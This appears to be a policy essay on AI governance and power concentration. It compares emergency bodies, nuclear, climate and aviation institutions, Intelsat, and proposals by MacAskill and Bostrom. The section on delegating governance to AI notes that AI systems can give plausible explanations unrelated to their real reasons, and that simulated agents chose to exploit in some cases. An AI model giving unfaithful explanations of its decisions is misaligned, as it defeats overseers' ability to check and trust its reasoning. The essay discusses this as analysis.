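The best objection to polycentric governance of AI is that it could be too slow. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) lists coordination delay among this approach's weaknesses, along with duplication, veto points and inconsistent standards. A company that used AI to speed up its research could pull far ahead while regulators were still negotiating.

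### One strong body under tight limits

A single body can act faster, and everyone knows whom to blame if it fails. Its founders could keep it from becoming a new concentration of power by giving it a narrow, short-term mandate and letting someone else decide whether to renew it.

In broad terms, the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority in an emergency, but only for six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned.

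This approach works only if someone else is strong enough to enforce the limits. Rost attributes the dictatorship's success to a society that expected dictators to step down and could punish them if they didn't. In the twentieth century, emergency powers often remained in force after the emergencies had ended.

Formal checks can also be weak. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a draft EU law on the right to strike and take other collective action. Their objections only obliged the European Commission to review the draft, and it could still have gone ahead. The Commission withdrew the draft, but said this was because it lacked support among member governments, and didn't accept that the parliaments were right.

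An AI regulator could be especially hard to remove if it employed most of the independent experts on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. An expiry date would help because the regulator would close unless its supporters had enough votes to renew it, and its opponents would no longer need enough votes to abolish it.

These answers suit different tasks, so a workable system would probably combine them. Halting a dangerous training run may require one body that can act within days, while sharing the economic gains can wait for slower bargaining among many parties. Institutions that don't depend on the fast body for information should hold the power to renew or dissolve it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also accept temporary centralisation when AI is advancing quickly, provided authority later returns to local bodies.

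### When to delegate governance to AI

Governance bodies could also respond faster by giving some of their work to AI systems. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in US administrative law, which deals with a similar problem. Government agencies know more about their fields than the legislators who create them or the judges who review them, and they sometimes pursue their own goals.

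American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and to be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Agencies must invite public comments on new rules and give their real reasons for a decision when they make it. A judge who knows little about toxicology can still check whether an agency considered the evidence and explained its choice.

Caputo applies these ideas to three tasks:

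- **Setting risk thresholds.** An AI system could research and propose the level of risk at which a model needs a full safety evaluation, under clear instructions, while an accountable person decides whether to accept it.
- **Planning safety tests.** An AI system could decide where a company's testers look for dangerous behaviour. It would explain its choices, and a person would approve any large change.
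- **Allocating computing power.** If access to AI becomes essential to daily life, people may need procedural rights against whoever rations it, as they have with public benefits.

He suggests that humans might decide some matters themselves or supervise them closely, including the most critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI.

The requirement to give reasons is the weak point, because an AI system can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also collected their agents' explanations, but caution that these don't establish why the agents chose as they did. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning could eventually give a better guarantee than we have with human officials. Until they do, delegation is safest where people can easily check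 the result and can reverse a mistake. Planning safety tests partly meets this standard, because human testers can spot-check the areas that the AI system chose to skip.

Delegation could also undermine the other safeguards. If ten regulators all relied on the same model, they might make the same mistake at the same time, and the system would effectively have one centre rather than ten. Using different models might help. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues put a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, in the same positions as Luna, the two made the same choice about whether to exploit only about two-thirds of the time. Sol started new exploitation in 42% of cases, compared with 32% for Luna.

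## The record of international control, standards and science bodies

Other fields have tried both a single strong body and many overlapping ones, and proposals for an international AI body usually start from one of these precedents. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out these analogies early. It explores a science commission like the IPCC and a standards organisation like the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The latter might also inspect data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants. The paper also discusses a body that would hold powerful AI itself and give countries access to it. One of its precedents for this is a nuclear authority that the United States proposed in 1946 but that was never created.

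Ho and colleagues had four aims in mind: spreading useful technology, harmonising regulation, making AI safe, and managing geopolitical risk. Only the last is mainly about power, and it concerns rivalry between states more than the position of companies.

The table applies the six tasks to each body's own field. For the IPCC, "seeing" means seeing climate change, and for the IAEA it means seeing hidden weapons programmes.

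| Body | Seeing | Deciding | Binding | Verifying | Sharing | Correcting itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 authority (planned) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| IAEA | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| IPCC | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| ICAO | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Internet bodies | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |

The existing bodies get "partly" for self-correction because their members can reform or overrule them, though none has an expiry date.

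### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that the United States would give up its nuclear monopoly on certain conditions. *The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946), the text of his speech, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives, which would help it recognise violations.

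International ownership would also have made inspection easier. Any uranium plant not run by the authority would have been a violation, so inspectors would not have had to work out what it was for, as they must when countries may run their own plants.

Baruch wanted swift punishment that none of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the whole system was working.

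The order of the plan's stages was a large part of the problem. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe it as containing a "hidden U.S. veto". The first step was a survey of Soviet uranium, with no American disclosure in return, so the United States could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn. The US commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that his own government wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

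Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, he wanted to leave enforcement measures until after the ban took effect. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

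A fairer sequence probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive, shows that he approved an offer of permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. He had also started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Many American officials didn't want to give up theirs either, and expected to keep their monopoly for years, though it ended in August 1949.

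Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail. They put particular weight on the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. The Security Council veto mattered little by comparison, although Baruch stressed it, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, and other countries could start one without the Council's permission.

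Of the models here, the Baruch Plan is the only one that would clearly have taken power away from the actor that held most of it. An AI version would require the United States, which hosts about three-quarters of large AI clusters, to give up its lead to a body in which China had a say. It would also mean taking the technology from private companies, whereas governments owned the early nuclear programmes. And no AI disaster has persuaded the public of the danger as Hiroshima did with nuclear weapons. But the Baruch Plan became official American policy within a year of the first bomb, so a sudden shock might make a similarly radical plan for AI politically possible, at least briefly.

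### Nuclear inspections

The IAEA, founded in 1957, left countries in control of their nuclear plants and checked how they used them. Its role grew with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes as a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the countries with weapons promised to pursue disarmament.

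Each country declares its nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the declaration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the agency's main tools: accounting for material as it moves through a plant, on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The agency has to establish that a declaration is correct, meaning everything on it is true, and complete, meaning it leaves nothing out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows both tests for its own framework. Completeness is harder to establish, because counting the barrels in a declared warehouse can't rule out a second, undeclared one. If inspectors don't have enough information, the agency can start a special inspection. Its Board of Governors can find that a country has broken the rules and refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can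 impose sanctions.

South Africa is the best-known success. It joined the treaty in 1991 and declared its nuclear material, but didn't mention that it had built weapons. In March 1993 President de Klerk announced that the country had made and then dismantled a small nuclear deterrent. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who worked on the agency's inspections, report that this involved seven gun-type devices. The agency added weapons specialists to its inspection team and widened the team's mandate to cover the old weapons programme. The inspectors found nothing to suggest that South Africa had kept any weapons, although *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Heinonen, 2014) notes that some checks on its uranium production continued after the agency's main report. But South Africa had decided to disarm without pressure from the agency, had done so before the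 inspectors arrived, and wanted the world to believe it.

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. The inspectors were checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct, not whether they left anything out. The programme came to light only in 1991, after the Gulf War, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) attributes its discovery partly to intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

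The agency learned from this. In an oral history by PNNL, an American government laboratory, the inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls how the cases of Iraq, South Africa and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. But countries can decline to sign it. They can also leave the treaty on 90 days' notice, as Rost points out, and North Korea did so in 2003. Iran stayed in, and in June 2025, years after the violations, the agency's board passed a resolution finding it in breach. A permanent member of the Security Council can also veto sanctions against itself or an ally.

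Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" reply that the agency started small too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the agency's first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that 178 of the 193 UN members now belong to it. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 studies and found that most analyses of the IAEA model stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies do most of the work, and countries don't agree on how dangerous AI is.

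A deeper difference, according to Rost, is that an inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one, whereas tests of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Counting chips comes closer to what the IAEA does. According to one study in Hatz's review, focusing on chips could make AI verification about as hard as nuclear verification, which inspectors have managed before. But chips give off no radiation, and anyone who gets hold of a trained model can copy it, which nobody can do with plutonium. Chip inspectors would also face the problem of undeclared sites, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq.

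The nuclear regime mostly preserved the existing distribution of power. It made it harder for new countries to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five permanent members of the Security Council kept theirs. An AI agency on the same pattern would protect whoever was ahead when it was created. That might be worth accepting to keep dangerous models from spreading, but the agency would do nothing about a company that already had a large lead.

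### Climate science by consensus

The IPCC reviews published research and does none of its own. One recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Few ministers will read such a report, so the summary matters most. Government delegates and scientists go through it line by line until they all agree. Ho and colleagues explain that, to protect the science, any change to the summary must be consistent with the full report.

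Once a government has approved a sentence, it can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign activists, so negotiators can start from shared facts. Getting that approval takes time and probably makes the text blander. The consistency rule stops a government from inserting something false, but not from deleting something true. Suppose a draft on AI stated that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power. The United States couldn't change the figure to 40%, but it could ask for "computing power is unevenly distributed", which is also true but much less useful.

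AI also changes faster than the climate. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal for an AI panel that would publish a full assessment every three years, with quicker reports on special topics. If computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will grow about 36-fold between one full assessment and the next. Ho and colleagues accept that keeping up might require a less formal panel with less political authority.

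Governments nominate the IPCC's experts. This works tolerably well because climate science is a mature field, and a government would embarrass itself by nominating someone with fringe views. The United Nations' AI panel has to work with research on the risks of advanced AI that is thinner and more divided, so a government could find a respectable expert for almost any position.

The IPCC gives small countries evidence they could not have paid for themselves, which helps them argue with large ones. It has not directly taken power from anyone.

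### Aviation and access to airspace

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has no police force, but it still gets countries to follow its safety standards. It monitors whether each country has adopted suitable rules and, in some cases, whether the country enforces them. Other countries can then refuse flights from those that fall short, so a government that neglects its safety inspectors may lose its airlines' access to foreign airports. Countries refuse these flights to protect their own citizens, and together their decisions enforce the standards.

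The international aviation system scrutinizes governments and leaves airlines to their national regulators, an arrangement that would suit AI companies with secrets to protect. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal by Trager and others for a body that would certify countries' AI regulation in the same way. Members would put up trade barriers against uncertified countries and against products with uncertified AI in their supply chains. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to computing power could be another incentive. There is some precedent for standards spreading beyond a body's members. Many countries outside the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, follow its rules because they see a benefit.

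A ban on an AI model is harder to enforce than a ban on an airline, because a plane is easy to see and has to land somewhere, whereas a model can cross a border as a file. A bigger difficulty is that a country may need the leading AI company more than the company needs that country. If France bans one country's airlines, others will fly the route, and the banned airlines suffer most. If France bans the company with by far the best AI, French firms lose something they can't replace, and the company still has its home market. The threat of exclusion would therefore work well on the companies and countries that are behind and badly on the leader, which matters most for power shifts. It would work better if several large markets acted together, or if the few firms that make advanced chips took part.

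Airlines also want planes to be safe, because crashes drive away passengers. A company that is gaining power has no similar reason to welcome a rule that limits that power. In aviation, too, the agreement covered safety but did not limit power. Zaidi and Dafoe mention proposals between 1920 and 1945 for international control of aviation, including military aircraft, but these failed and air forces stayed under national control.

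### The internet's many small bodies

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies on ICAO, the IAEA, the IPCC and others, predicts that overlapping institutions will govern AI, since states now prefer extending old institutions to founding new ones. Microsoft is one of the five largest owners of AI computing power and may well prefer this arrangement to a single strong regulator, but people with no such stake have reached similar conclusions.

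*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) responds to a call, led by Finland and Norway, for tighter controls on frontier models and possibly a new international institution. Komaitis supports mandatory testing but is wary of a new institution, because the internet became global without any one body running it. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes the technical standards that let networks connect, regional registries hand out addresses, and ICANN coordinates domain names and other identifiers.

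Komaitis's best example is computer security. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet, and the response was disorganised. The United States then set up a centre to coordinate responses to such incidents, but it never became a world authority. Instead, response teams formed in many countries and industries, and in 1990 they created FIRST, a forum for exchanging information. Komaitis wants national AI safety institutes to develop in the same way. An institute in Nairobi might notice a problem with local languages that a Californian tester would miss, and common methods would let an institute in London check the result.

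This arrangement is good at spotting problems, and it can survive the failure or capture of any one member. It also meets some of Ostrom's conditions for polycentric governance, since each body has a job that fits its scale and the bodies have ways to cooperate. But internet standards need little outside enforcement because a network that ignores them can't exchange data with the others, while an AI company that refuses to let an institute test its model loses nothing comparable.

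Komaitis accepts that AI is "far more concentrated" than the internet, and sees this as a reason to spread expertise, so that governments don't depend on a few companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. He is right that governments need their own experts. However, if one company can decide who sees its best model, fifty institutes may learn no more about it than one would. The institutes would need a legal right of access, and the government of the country where the company operates is best placed to grant it.

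The internet's history gives another reason for doubt. Google, Amazon and Meta built their businesses on its open standards and are now among the largest owners of AI computing power. The technical bodies did their job of keeping the network running, but they had no mandate to stop a few firms from using it to become powerful.

### What a handful of precedents can show

The bodies that were created mostly managed risks and left the strongest actors in place, while the plan to take power from its main holder failed. A plausible reason is that powerful states must agree to an international body before it can bind them. But this pattern comes from five cases that people picked knowing how each had turned out.

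Proposals for AI institutions tend to draw on famous bodies that survived. Ho and colleagues mention that negotiations over how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention failed, and few people propose a similar convention for AI. *International AI Institutions* covers 59 examples of older institutions, but they were chosen as possible models for AI, so the share that succeeded wouldn't show how often such bodies succeed in general.

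It is also hard to tell what effect a body had. Most of the IAEA's 178 members might never have built a bomb even without the agency, and there is no comparable history without it to check against. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed. They recommend studying the decisions along the way more than the outcome. On this approach, Wallace's complaint about the order of disclosures is useful whether or not the plan had a chance, because any staged AI agreement will face the same problem.

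Hatz defends analogies on similar grounds, arguing that a precedent can warn of a mistake or make it possible to discuss a bold idea, even when the technologies differ. Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, calls analogies a useful start but cautions that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. The precedents are therefore better for finding weak points in a design than for estimating whether an AI body would work. Such weak points include undeclared sites and a leader too important to exclude.

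## The record of jointly owned international projects

The bodies in the last section mostly made rules for technology that someone else owned. In a jointly owned project, several countries pay for the technology, own it together and vote on how to use it. A country that is behind in the technology can then influence the leader as a co-owner, instead of having to inspect it or shut it out.

The closest precedent for AI is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States was far enough ahead in this technology to build a network alone, but it shared ownership with its allies and gave them more votes nine years later.

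### How Intelsat divided its votes

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set up Intelsat under an interim agreement. Each member's share of the costs was also its share of the satellites and the votes. The United States started with 60.1%, according to William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). Shares were based on estimates of each country's international phone traffic, but long-distance domestic calls also counted, so calls to Hawaii and Guam raised the American share. Existing members' shares would shrink as other countries joined, but the new members could receive at most 17% between them, and the United States could never fall below 50.5%.

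Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so the United States could carry them alone. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets a stricter rule for fourteen more important matters, including budgets, launches and the choice of satellite. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5 points. At the start the threshold was 72.6%, so the United States needed almost a third of the votes it didn't hold.

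Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5% of the votes, so at least one European member had to agree. But if the members hadn't reached a decision after 60 days, the required margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 points for budgets, contracts, launches and the type of satellite for the first global system. The three non-European allies could then supply exactly enough votes, so the Europeans could delay these decisions for two months but couldn't veto them. Members made most decisions unanimously, which makes it hard to tell how much the thresholds mattered, though people bargain differently when they know who would win a vote.

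The voting figures understate American control of Intelsat. COMSAT, a private company set up under a 1962 act of Congress, represented the United States and also managed the whole system.

INTELSAT's permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation* (1971), took effect in 1973 and required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979. No governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess was split equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes.

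A country with 40% of the votes could still keep its opponents from reaching two-thirds. But on a board of twenty, any seventeen governors could overrule it, so the United States now needed three allies to block something that everyone else wanted. It had lost its guaranteed veto without a war or a crisis. None of the bodies in the last section took as much formal power from the country that led the technology.

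### Why the United States shared control

The allies lacked the leverage to demand this. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they didn't have the technology. COMSAT easily raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the 1964 agreement existed.

The main motive was the Cold War. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. He accepted a report that recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system. The government hoped that satellites would help keep poorer countries from turning communist, and a shared network made better propaganda than an American one.

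The US government also wanted to prevent a monopoly. AT&T, the phone company that carried almost all international calls from the United States, was planning its own satellites. AT&T's design needed expensive ground stations, and the company had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. Intelsat let the government choose a different design, which the armed forces also preferred because its ground stations were simpler.

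The United States was also in a hurry, partly because phone companies were about to lay new Atlantic cables. It kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks because it expected them to ask for one vote per country. It had a signed agreement within two years of the 1962 act. In exchange for favourable terms, it promised to negotiate a permanent treaty later. American officials expected their lead to shrink anyway, and they cared most about the early choice of satellite.

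That last calculation may not apply to AI, because a lead in AI might help a country build better AI, whereas a lead in satellites does little to speed up the design of the next satellite. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to grow. Armed forces also kept separate classified satellites, so sharing Intelsat didn't mean sharing the most sensitive technology. Keeping sensitive technology separate would be harder with AI, because a model that designs office software may also be able to plan a cyberattack.

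Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001. By then it had competition from national and regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. A US Senate committee argued that one competitor should no longer enjoy the privileges of an intergovernmental body. The case for sharing control had also depended on Cold War rivalry, so much of the American interest in Intelsat faded when the Cold War ended.

### CERN and its equal votes

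People often suggest CERN, the European physics laboratory, as the model for a joint AI project. Each member country has one vote on its council, however much it pays. This is fairer to small countries, but countries can agree to it more easily when the project produces published physics instead of profits or weapons. The United States, which hosts most large AI clusters, would be unlikely to accept a vote equal to New Zealand's.

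In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) adds that a laboratory with staff from all over the world would struggle to stop spies from stealing its models. CERN doesn't have this problem because fundamental physics has few secrets worth stealing. He also doubts that such a laboratory could keep up with companies.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill has since drafted a plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The organisation would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He supports the plan only tentatively and expects many of its details to be wrong.

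The proposed project would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan could join later, but MacAskill hopes that leaving it out of the founding group would make it easier for China to join too.

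The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project only if the organisation approved and could check that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. The organisation could change this limit as training became more efficient.

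Non-members that kept to the limit and didn't attack members would count as "in good standing". They would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the models, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

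Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that if other countries have real influence over only a few decisions, the United States is more likely to agree and the project is less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. The plan's success therefore depends on how well it protects their influence over those decisions.

### Who could outvote the United States

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its goals, and when to deploy it or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In MacAskill's summary of the plan, these decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders.

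The founders together hold 67% of the equity, just over the 66.7% they would need if every share carried a vote. The eight smaller founders hold an average of 1.9% each, so the United States could lose the support of hardly any of them unless it found votes elsewhere.

But companies and individuals can't vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and shares without votes didn't count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds threshold alone. It's also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, since the draft treaty promises influence only to members.

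| Equity that carries votes | Total points | US share of votes | Could the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Founders, and countries that bought the whole 23% | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Founders, and the 10% for countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The outcome depends on who buys the shares. To push the United States below two-thirds, other countries need to buy just over 1 of the 23 points if the 10% carries votes, and more than 11 if it doesn't. Companies might well outbid them, since the shares could be extremely valuable.

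In the cases where the United States can reach two-thirds alone, the only check on it is the requirement that enough founders agree. MacAskill's draft treaty omits this requirement, so a major decision needs only two-thirds of the vote share. The omission may be an oversight, because his summary of the plan includes the requirement. Under the draft, major decisions include treaty amendments and rulings on which countries are in good standing, so the United States could rewrite the treaty by itself with 67.5% of the votes.

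On another reading, non-voting shares still count towards the total, so the United States would need 14.7 more points from other countries. A treaty should settle which reading applies, because the allies would have a strong veto under this one and none under the other.

Intelsat's 1964 voting rule required support to exceed the largest member's own votes by a set margin, so the United States would still have needed allies if its share had grown. An AI treaty could copy that rule or cap the largest member's votes at 40%, as Intelsat did in 1973.

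With a better voting rule, the allies could stop the United States from using the organisation for something they opposed, but they still couldn't win a vote to penalise it for breaking the rules. Enforcement is a major decision in the draft, and the allies could never have more than 48% of the votes as long as every share counted, or even that many if companies held some of the shares.

### Open Global Investment

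Bostrom's alternative would leave AI development to companies. In his Open Global Investment model, one or more AI companies would sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. He sees the present situation as an imperfect version of this model. Anyone with access to the stock market can already buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, though a few people control most of the votes.

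The model needs no new treaty and little public money, so it could start sooner than an international organisation. Foreign politicians and business owners who held shares would have a reason to protect the company rather than sabotage it. Bostrom also points out that a dangerous project would need approval from both the company and its host government, whereas a dangerous government project would need only the government's. This is a useful check if the company and the government are independent, but they might want the same thing.

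Even if ownership were spread widely, a few shareholders could still control the company. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and a limit of perhaps 20% on any one country's holding. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1% would cast 91% of the votes. He suggests the most powerful shares could go to "key parties", so the choice of those parties would affect who controls the company far more than opening the rest of it to investors.

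The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, so most people could buy very few shares. Bostrom replies that a project owned by the United States alone would be even more unequal. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for a nationalised American project, even if all Americans benefited equally. He adds that national wealth funds and charities could buy shares for people who can't afford them.

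That is a reasonable reply to people who want nationalisation, but it doesn't show that Open Global Investment would be fairer than a shared project. MacAskill's plan allocates some equity by population, so poor countries would receive shares without buying them.

Readers of Bostrom's paper also objected that his model would make the founders and early investors of AI companies very rich, even though some of them may have made the world less safe. He answered that governments could tax very large gains more heavily, provided the rates stayed well below confiscatory levels.

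### Holding the host country to the deal

Both plans leave the United States in physical control of much of the project, and the United States has broken a similar agreement before. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing in 1943 to cooperate on atomic energy, and in 1944 they agreed to continue after the war. In 1946, after the bomb had been built, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from technology it had helped to develop.

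Bostrom thinks investors would be safer than treaty partners. Under American law, Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, and the other country has no remedy in American courts. But the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, and this protects foreign shareholders too.

But compensating a shareholder for seized shares does not restore its votes. Bostrom mentions that the United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty, and that in 1980 the Supreme Court awarded them $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. A foreign government that had bought AI shares for the votes, to protect itself from American domination, could similarly lose those votes and receive only money, years later.

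The government might not need to seize the company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of essential goods and compel companies to accept defence contracts. A president could perhaps use it to direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Shareholders would still own their companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the act would allow this without approval from Congress or the courts.

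MacAskill therefore relies on physical checks. Half of the project's computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt its model weights and give each founding country a part, so that nobody could read them unless six of the nine countries agreed.

A method called secret sharing makes this possible. The project could hide the encryption key as the starting height of a curve and give each founder one point on it. For the right type of curve, any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while five points fit every possible key equally well.

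Splitting the key protects weights in storage. But a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run a model, and whoever seized that data centre might be able to copy them. So this check would work best on models the founders hadn't yet agreed to use.

It isn't clear how many leaders would have to agree to trigger a kill switch. If one were enough, any founder could threaten to shut the project down. Bostrom describes a safer version in which several countries regularly send coded messages to the data centres, which keep running as long as enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stop sending before the data centres shut down.

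Even so, American engineers could try to remove the switches from data centres on American soil while soldiers kept foreign inspectors out. The project would need a design that destroyed or disabled the chips if anyone tampered with them, and its partners would have to trust that the design worked.

For now, allies can probably best put pressure on the United States through the supply chain. Forethought notes that the United States can't currently replace the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan or the chip-making machines that ASML makes in the Netherlands. That pressure would weaken if the United States built its own industry or stockpiled enough chips, so allies have a reason to bargain early.

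### The people outside the project

The nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's population. MacAskill accepts that this is unjust to everyone else but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way for countries other than the United States to have a real say. He argues that a larger group would take longer to agree and that the United States might refuse to join it.

The equity for other countries is meant to soften this, but the amounts are small. If every country were in good standing, India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, would receive about 0.9% before it bought anything. The average smaller founder would hold twice that. Even a small share of AGI profits could be worth a great deal, but it might come with no votes. If so, the arrangement would fail the test of non-domination, however generous the members were.

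Countries left out could also respond by building their own AI. Bostrom notes that neither plan would prevent this without further agreements. The Soviet Union launched a rival to Intelsat in 1971. That rival stayed small, but China has a much stronger position in AI than the Soviet Union had in communications satellites.

### The case against a monopoly

MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI. If no competitor were close behind, the project could pause for a few months at a critical point to make its systems safer, and it would have less reason to build dangerous weapons. He also argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country, because each partner would insist on checks against the others.

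However, a monopoly would remove competition as a check, and whichever government ran the United States would control the largest shareholder's votes. A small group could seize power with a system it used only internally. It's unclear whether internal use would count as "deployment" and so require the allies' approval.

Bostrom doesn't take a side on whether there should be one company or several. If the main danger is a careless race, he thinks the host country could license a single company and block its rivals. If AGI is more like earlier technologies, competition would probably lower prices and speed up progress. A reply to comments on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* expresses doubt that a joint project should simply try to stop the technology from spreading.

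Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade. It lost that near-monopoly because other people could build satellites and lay cables that customers could switch to. Intelsat for AGI would restrict training rival frontier models, the equivalent of building those alternatives, so its members couldn't count on competitors to correct it.

The draft treaty is an interim arrangement, and members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But five years after AGI could be too late to bargain if the United States no longer needed its partners' chips, money or researchers. A safer design would set the deadline before AGI and let the restrictions on outside training lapse unless six of the nine founders voted to renew them.

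## The record of independent national agencies

Most of the leading AI companies are American, and American agencies can bind them without their consent, whereas an international project can bind the United States only if it agrees. The country's own agencies may therefore matter more than any treaty. Central banks, safety regulators and competition authorities each restrain powerful interests in a different way. In June 2026, a Supreme Court ruling greatly weakened the protection from the president that most independent US agencies had, though not the Federal Reserve's.

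### Central banks

Many central banks became independent because governments found it hard to keep promises about inflation. Suppose a government promises 2% inflation and unions accept 2% pay rises. If the government then lets prices rise by 5% before an election, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. Next time the unions expect this and ask for 5%, so the country gets higher inflation and no extra jobs. *Central bank independence* (Nagel, 2026) traces this argument to economics papers from 1977 and 1983. The remedy was to give control over inflation policy to people who don't have to win elections.

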